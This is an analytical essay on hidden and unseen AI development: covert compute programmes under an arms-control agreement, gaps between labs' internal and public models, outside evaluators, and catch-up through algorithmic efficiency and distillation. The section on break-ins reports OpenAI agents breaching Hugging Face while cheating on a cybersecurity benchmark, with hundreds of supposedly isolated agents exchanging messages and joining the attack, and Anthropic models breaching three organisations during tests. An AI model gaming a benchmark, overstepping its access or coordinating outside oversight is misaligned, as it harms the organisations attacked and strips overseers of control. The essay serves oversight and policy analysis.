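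In Hamamoto's main scenario, large owners and suppliers declare their purchases and sales for the count, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. About 1 per cent of sales still can't be traced to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and some owners had retired old chips. Analysts later find half of that 1 per cent in satellite images. The remaining 0.5 per cent would be about 1.4 million H100e, close to the supplement's median.

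Astral Codex Ten gives a higher figure for untraced chips, 1.5 per cent of the existing stock. Alexander isn't one of the six authors and speaks only for himself, so the supplement is the better source for their view.

Several governments could pay for a programme of this size from a secret budget. At the scenario's price of roughly $10,000 per H100e, the median hidden programme would need about $15 billion of hardware. That is a lot of money to hide, but it is under 4 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested in 2025.

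### The chance of detection

The AI Futures Project is very confident that no hidden programme would remain by 2040 in its scenario. This confidence depends on better technology, including lie detectors and tools that check what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets. Without such technology, the team is less sure, but still thinks someone would very likely detect a programme with the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips.

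Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the data centre monitoring would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more sceptical. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems are missing, and that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owned. A reliable lie detector would be a remarkable invention in itself. The project's confident predictions about the later years of the agreement therefore depend partly on future inventions, and shouldn't be applied to an agreement that governments might sign next year.

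In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can automate the work of programmers. The team considers hidden programmes much more worrying if the agreement comes after AI reaches that point, because a state could then start its programme with AI systems that already do much of the research. It would need fewer people and could move faster.

Members of the team had different intuitions about hidden programmes while they were writing, and they still list the subject among those that most need further work. Hamamoto found updates to the supplements as late as 23 September 2026.

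### Why the authors expect slow progress

The main reason is the difference in compute. If about half of the world's 200 million H100e is used for AI research and development at the start of 2029, a hidden programme with 500,000 H100e would have one two-hundredth as much compute. A programme with the median of 1.5 million H100e would have about one sixty-seventh as much.

The gap then widens. By 2034 in the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e, almost all of it under inspection. Inspectors also watch the chip factories, so the hidden programme can't easily keep pace. If it still has 500,000 H100e, its share of the world's compute has fallen below a thousandth of one per cent.

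According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion* and gain a decisive advantage. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. The team expects an open race to get from automated programming to superintelligence in about one year.

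With 1.5 per cent of 200 million H100e, the hidden programme would have 3 million, against 100 million used for research in the open world. If progress slowed in exact proportion, the hidden programme would need about 33 years to match one year of open progress. But the open world's chips are divided among companies that repeat much of each other's work, so comparing the programme with their total overstates its disadvantage. "North of a decade" is consistent with 33 years and also with 11, which would leave little margin because the scenario's agreement has to last 11 years to reach 2040.

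The hidden programme's goal also matters. The paper focuses mostly on superintelligence, but a programme with 500,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of their top speed could repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4's, in about a month. The median programme of 1.5 million H100e would have nearly as much hardware as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said had crossed its Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI had more hardware by then, but it also had to serve its customers, whereas a hidden programme could use almost all of its hardware for research.

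The slow progress that the model predicts therefore applies to the race for superintelligence. A hidden programme of the same size could probably reach the dangerous cyber abilities of 2026 fairly quickly, especially with several years of published research to draw on. In the paper's scenario, defenders have much stronger systems by 2030, which might offset this threat. It is much less clear whether defence would keep up with attack in every field, including biology.

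### Whether better methods would leak

A hidden programme may be unable to get more chips, but it can still learn to use the ones it has better. Plan A seems to make this easier, because it requires companies to publish almost all their AI research so that outsiders can look for dangers. The staff of a hidden programme could read all of it without publishing their own.

One reply is that the open world should improve its AI mainly by adding compute and heavily restrict the search for better algorithms, so that there are few new algorithms to leak. Hamamoto gives a further reason for this choice, which is that an owner can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

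This is a good answer to the problem of leaks, but a hidden programme could also discover algorithms for itself. Its researchers would already be breaking the agreement, so a ban on certain research wouldn't stop them. A shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back, because a programme with one two-hundredth of the hardware could test far fewer ideas.

The strength of this limit depends on how much AI progress depends on compute, and people disagree about that. In the public discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms requires large amounts of it. Another thought that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. On the second view, counting chips helps only until someone finds such a method. By some very uncertain estimates, a human brain does about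 as many operations per second as a single H100. If so, 1.5 million H100e would be a great deal of hardware for anyone who could use it as well as a brain does, though nobody knows how to do that.

A third reader raised a harder problem. If both governments learned of such a method, each could run it secretly, and inspectors in the large data centres wouldn't detect it. The agreement would then survive only if both governments were afraid to use it. The replies in the discussion didn't solve this problem.

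Some participants preferred to restrict compute and let research on algorithms continue more slowly. One guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. But it would also make any given hidden programme more important. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips are trivial beside the billions in declared data centres, but in a world that had stopped making AI chips, they might power the largest AI project on Earth.

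### What China does openly

The AI 2040 model describes what China could do under a hypothetical agreement. The public evidence mostly shows that China currently announces its ambitions and depends on companies to achieve them.

China's government describes computing power as a "key productive force" of the digital economy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) notes that the government compares compute with water in agricultural civilisation and electricity in industrial civilisation. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025) reports a national goal of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025. An EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the goal equals about 105,000 H100e if it counts operations at the same precision. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100e in total by the end of that year. The goal was public, but outsiders can learn little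 from it about how much hardware China has.

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, began as a private project. Its parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, spent about $180 million on two data centres. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that only four other Chinese companies had as many AI chips at the time, all of them major technology companies. An investment fund was an unusual place for so much AI hardware, but High-Flyer didn't hide it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the growing stock of chips in interviews with the Chinese press in 2023.

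Some work aimed explicitly at AGI is public too. The Washington Times (2025) describes an effort in Wuhan to develop a more powerful AI system by letting it learn in interactive environments. The article draws on a presentation by Georgetown University analysts, including William Hannas, who once ran the CIA's study of open sources on Chinese science and technology. The analysts consider the Wuhan effort one of China's most aggressive attempts at AGI, and they described it without secret information.

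Military demand is also partly visible. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, tries to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports evidence that the PLA seeks advanced American-designed chips and uses Chinese companies' large language models. The PLA also builds prototypes and buys systems on short timelines. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that the vast majority of the newer suppliers and research institutions in its data weren't under American sanctions.

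This is some evidence that China doesn't have a separate military programme far ahead of its companies, since an army with much better models of its own would have less reason to use commercial ones. The evidence isn't strong, because a secret programme might not share its models with ordinary military units, and its purchases wouldn't appear in published notices.

Links between the military and the data centres are easy to overstate. Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such links, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that 88 of them had at least one documented tie to the PLA, the defence industry or an organisation under American sanctions. Strider concludes that the construction was meant to serve military objectives from the beginning, but the count doesn't establish this. Only about 10 per cent of the organisations had even one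 documented tie, and large construction and telecommunications firms in many countries also work for the armed forces. The finding does support the more modest conclusion that outsiders can't safely treat a Chinese data centre as civilian just because a company owns it.

The total amount of hardware in China also limits what the state could have hidden so far. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Most of China's were weaker than an H100, which is consistent with its total of about 2 million H100e. A hidden programme of 1.5 million H100e would have used three quarters of that total, and one of 500,000 would have used a quarter.

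Chinese companies were already short of compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described how they compensate with clever engineering, such as models that activate only part of the network for each token. If the state had taken a large share of the country's chips from them, they would probably have struggled to release competitive models. China therefore probably did not have a hidden programme as large as the AI 2040 median at the end of 2025. A programme with a few tens of thousands of H100e would have been much easier to miss. The largest programme China could hide also grows every year as it makes and imports more chips.

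The same calculation should make China worry about the United States. The United States has three times as many accelerators as China, so its government could hide the same number of chips by diverting a share one-third as large.

### Secret sites and missing evidence

The public case that China already has a secret AGI site is speculative. An online essay, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, proposes a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing as a possible site. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground building there. The essay argues that the complex is large enough for a giant data centre and that its military purpose would explain the tight security. The same would be true of any large military headquarters. The site could hold a hidden programme,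 but there is no public evidence that it does.

How much should the lack of evidence reassure anyone? That depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice a programme if there were one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that a hidden programme exists. If the available methods would have exposed it 70 per cent of the time, then finding nothing should reduce this belief to about 7 per cent:

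(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

If the methods would have exposed it only 20 per cent of the time, the belief falls to just under 17 per cent, so the search has hardly helped. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely outsiders are to notice a hidden AI programme, because there is no known set of past cases to calculate it from.

The chance of detection also depends on who is looking and how large the programme is. An intelligence agency with intercepted messages and human sources can learn more from finding nothing than a researcher who has only satellite images and procurement notices. Both can rule out a programme of a million chips more confidently than one of ten thousand. When a government says publicly that it has seen no sign of a hidden programme, outsiders still have to judge how hard it looked and whether it would have told them if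 it had found one.

Even a perfect search for secret AI projects today would not resolve the main worry, which is that a state might start one later. China and the United States currently gain more from building AI in the open, with private money and paying customers, than they would from hiding it. An agreement that made open development illegal would change those incentives, so their present openness is weak evidence of how they would behave afterwards. In the AI 2040 model, China starts to divert chips a year before the agreement begins, when doing so doesn't yet break any promise, so inspections that began on the day of signing would start a year too late.

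## The view that capability grows unseen inside known companies

A state that builds AI in secret has to hide chips, electricity use and people, but a well-known company can keep a new capability secret without hiding any of these. Satellite images may show that its data centre has doubled in size, but not that the model inside has become much better at breaking into computer networks. Outsiders could therefore monitor every building the leading developers use and still learn about new capabilities months late.

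Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set out this concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expects companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can. A company always has a model before releasing it, so the concern depends on how long the company waits and what it does with the model in the meantime. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, but a chatbot of that period could help researchers only a little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from early chatbots into their text editors. Staff now use AI agents, which are models that run code themselves and can delegate hours of work to other agents, so six months of exclusive use is much more useful to a company than it was then.

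### How internal use could speed up research

The worry is about a feedback loop:

1. A company trains a model that is better at programming and running experiments than anything on sale.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, test ideas and produce training data.
3. The next model arrives sooner as a result, and does a larger share of the work on its own successor.
4. Outsiders see only the models that the company releases, so they notice the acceleration late.

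The endpoint of this process is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

The gap between a company's internal and public capability can widen even if its release delay stays the same. Public models have recently improved by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a six-month delay puts a company's internal models about 7 points ahead of its public ones. If the company's pace doubles, the same delay creates a 14-point gap, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini and o3.

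Many company safety policies were slow to account for this. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that these policies focused on testing models before public release. Such tests make sense when the main risk is to the customer, but they come too late if the company's own use of the model is dangerous or if someone steals it before release.

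### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of such an acceleration comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

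METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which are better than any released model.

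Adding those three internal models to the graph changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

METR is also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the strongest point in favour of the view. Anthropic was adding chips all along, and outsiders could see some of them, but the acceleration came from something that does not visibly change a building. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or nearly ten months of the extra year of progress, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

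Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. It may seem odd that people who work 12 times as fast only double the pace of progress, but the two figures are compatible. Suppose half the time in a research project is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI speeds up only the staff work, the project takes

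0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54

of its former time, so research goes about 1.85 times as fast. On these invented proportions, even infinitely fast staff could only double the pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The 12-fold figure also comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

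Anthropic keeps a separate index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its internal research by mid-2027. The forecast is weakly supported because it relies on only six months of data.

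The doubling is also uncertain. METR's estimate for the index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

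Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable, but keeping the causes secret also helps Anthropic against its competitors.

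### How long the public waited

The delay between a company's knowledge and the public's can be calculated in a few cases.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic finished training Model 2 | July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic finished training Model 3 | August–September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
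| Anthropic finished training Model 4 | September–October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months |
| Anthropic plausibly passed its own warning threshold | By 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Nearly 4 months or more |

For the three Anthropic models, the last date is when METR described them, at which point none was on sale. Staff may also have used early versions before training finished, so the table probably understates how long Anthropic had the advantage.

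*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for the warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the automation of research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic intends to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time the threshold is reached.

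Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The company was less sure in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

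The data are too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. That uncertainty matters, and a reader of the public statement would have missed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report, partly because its staff survey was too small and imprecise to support the conclusion.

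Anthropic's August denial of a twofold acceleration is now weak counter-evidence. By early November, the company was warning prospective shareholders that it “may imminently meet” the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### What outsiders learned from break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes them as "internal AI agents". An internal agent can run on a released model, so the description doesn't show whether these agents ran on an unreleased one.

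Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even a fully honest developer may leave outsiders with a false picture, because it can't disclose what it hasn't noticed.

The attack led to an outside investigation that would otherwise have been unlikely. METR and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted afterwards that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).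 The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents' work was often wrong or hard to follow.

Anthropic then announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models was internal, so that case involved an unreleased system. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That number is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is roughly right, people who judged OpenAI's systems by its products knew little about how those systems behaved inside the company.

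### What limits the gap

Companies also have reasons to disclose what their models can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results and announced a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. The public learned of a dangerous capability before it could buy the product, although Anthropic chose when to disclose the capability and how much to reveal.

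Competition also pushes companies to release their models. A model that only employees use earns nothing directly, and a rival may sell a similar one within weeks. Anthropic has to tell investors about serious risks before it sells shares, which is how the warning about its threshold became public. Employees also talk to outsiders, though OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

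The evidence therefore supports a gap of months between internal and public capability, and no public evidence points to a gap of years. Months still matter when progress is this fast. Downloadable models lag the leading companies' public models by six or seven months at cyber tasks. If those companies' internal models are three or four months ahead of their public ones, the full lag is closer to ten months. A government that judges the leaders by their released products will underestimate them and overestimate how close everyone else is.

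The gap between a company's internal and public models could grow if internal use became more valuable than sales. Chips that serve customers can't be used for research, and competitors can learn from a released model's outputs. A company that expected its AI to double the pace of research again might reasonably keep its best model to itself. Investors would have to accept the lost revenue, but they might if they shared that expectation.

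### What the law requires

Disclosure laws cover internal models only loosely. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to submit a quarterly summary of the assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model reports to describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also provides for private reports to regulators.

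Charnock and colleagues object that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal deployment a developer must give. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies two further problems. The boundary between research, which may be exempt, and regulated deployment is unclear, so a company might classify a system as research even though its whole staff uses it. Regulators also can't easily ask about a system they don't know exists, so they need some oversight already in place to get the information that oversight requires.

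Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should report:

- how each internal model relates to the public ones, and how it scores on tests of AI research skill
- what share of the company's internal AI use runs on internal models
- how long the models work without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

Developers would update the test scores after each major new version, or every 90 days if that came sooner. An update would have covered Model 2 by late October if Anthropic finished it in July and reported on schedule.

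Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a company revealed it was shifting compute from customers to its own research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. The proposal would therefore give the public only summaries and send the details to regulators and trusted outside parties. A developer's own government would then learn more than a rival government, which would see only the summaries.

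### Evaluators inside the companies

The other remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, signed a White House accord to work with “an independent external auditor or evaluator”. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

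The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

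The resulting agreements differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of four agreements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
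| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

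Both evaluators may tell the public about the redactions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

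METR will also work at OpenAI to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI describes the scope as narrower than METR had proposed.

It is also hard for evaluators to be independent, because the companies choose them. Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. METR accepts no payment from developers, but it still depends on them for access.

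Even when outsiders have good access, it takes time for the public to learn what they find. Apollo's pilot will last until about March 2027 if it began when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than three months apart, so the company could train a model, use it internally and replace it before Apollo finishes its work.

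## The view that efficiency, copying and theft let smaller programmes catch up

By the time outsiders learn what a leading company's system can do, a much smaller developer may be only months from matching it. A capability is hardest to reach the first time. After that, other developers know it is possible, better methods make it cheaper to reach, and they can copy, download or steal a finished model. People who take this view worry more about how many developers follow than about who comes first, because a follower may need so little hardware that nobody thinks to monitor it.

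*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that any given budget buys a better model than before, which helps the leaders too. The access effect can be very large. Training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

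Better chips account for part of this. The rest comes from *algorithmic efficiency*, which improves when a new method reaches the same performance with less compute.

### How a four-year run becomes a five-month one

Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 10,000 H100e working at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would last

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would finish in about 145 days. Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year. After two years the run needs only 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 H100e can do it in about 160 days. That much hardware is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At the rental prices Denain and Wu used, the run would cost roughly $60 million to $115 million, which many governments and a good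 number of companies could pay.

The calculation leaves out experiments, data and failed runs. At OpenAI in 2024, the final run accounted for only a tenth of the spending on compute. If the same were true of this programme, the whole effort would again occupy 10,000 H100e for more than four years, and the programme would have to wait about two more years for that time to fall to six months. A follower should need fewer experiments than a pioneer because it knows what worked, but final runs were also a small share of the spending at MiniMax and Z.ai.

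### How fast the requirement falls

Threefold a year is near the low end of the estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Estimates vary this much partly because researchers measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. In a later update, their 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times, also from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year by combining scores from many tests and modelling how they depend on compute and time. As a check, it also looks for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute.

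The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit whose researchers, Barnett among them, want governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a trend line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement of which lines to trust. For the following year the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

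Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies. Its author guesses that the rate is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, but says the guess might change from one day to the next. The different rates give very different answers in the example above.

| Annual fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
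| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 161 days |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 40 days |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 60-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 10 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe. It would mean matching Grok 4 with slightly less compute than Meta used in 2023 for Llama 2-13B, which scores about 42 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rate that fits the first few months after a breakthrough probably can't continue for years.

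The compute needed to match a model can fall sharply in the first few months, though. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scores 147.4 on the index. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released the following January, scores 148.2 and took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth as much as Grok 4. The 10,000 H100e in the example could have trained it in 17 days. But OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly worse. A large part of the eighty-six-fold drop therefore reflects how inefficient Grok 4's training was. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models speculative.

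All these studies have similar weaknesses. Developers tune newer models to the tests, so scores can improve faster than usefulness. Newer models also tend to reason for longer, so each answer takes more compute, which offsets some of the savings in training. And a study that assumes every developer has equally good methods at any one time may be badly wrong, since some plainly have better methods. One critic calculated that, because of this assumption, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than Epoch AI's author had estimated in an earlier paper, and the author called the objection potentially devastating. It's reasonable to conclude that the compute requirement falls several-fold a year and to distrust any more exact figure.

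*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both save more compute at larger scale. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works this way, small developers benefit less from it. However, the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, and they did not measure improvements in data or post-training by experiment. A follower that trains at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also be operating at a large enough scale to get large savings.

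### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation saves compute because the weaker model learns from worked solutions and needs less trial and error. In one early case, researchers distilled Google's language model BERT into a version that kept 97 per cent of its abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train.

Training a small model on a larger model's outputs transfers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with smaller models trained this way. R1 scores 97 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), scores 84 per cent on MATH but only 34 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a small copy could acquire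 a well-defined skill much more easily than broad scientific knowledge. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the saving across a wide range of abilities is several-fold.

American developers say that Chinese competitors do this on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a national security law journal.

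These are accusations by rivals, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved. But the quantities are large enough to matter. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Kimi K2.5 came from one of the accused companies, so its low training figure may be partly due to Claude. Analysts usually count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, so catching up seems to take less compute than it would for a programme working alone.

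Distillation from a commercial model is also visible to the company that runs the model, which can see the accounts and the questions. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they took place on its own service, whereas a developer that copies from a downloaded model leaves no such record.

### Downloading a finished model

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so its users don't have to train it. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open-weight models fill about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that even models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

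Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a leading closed model that was not significantly better than the open one. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

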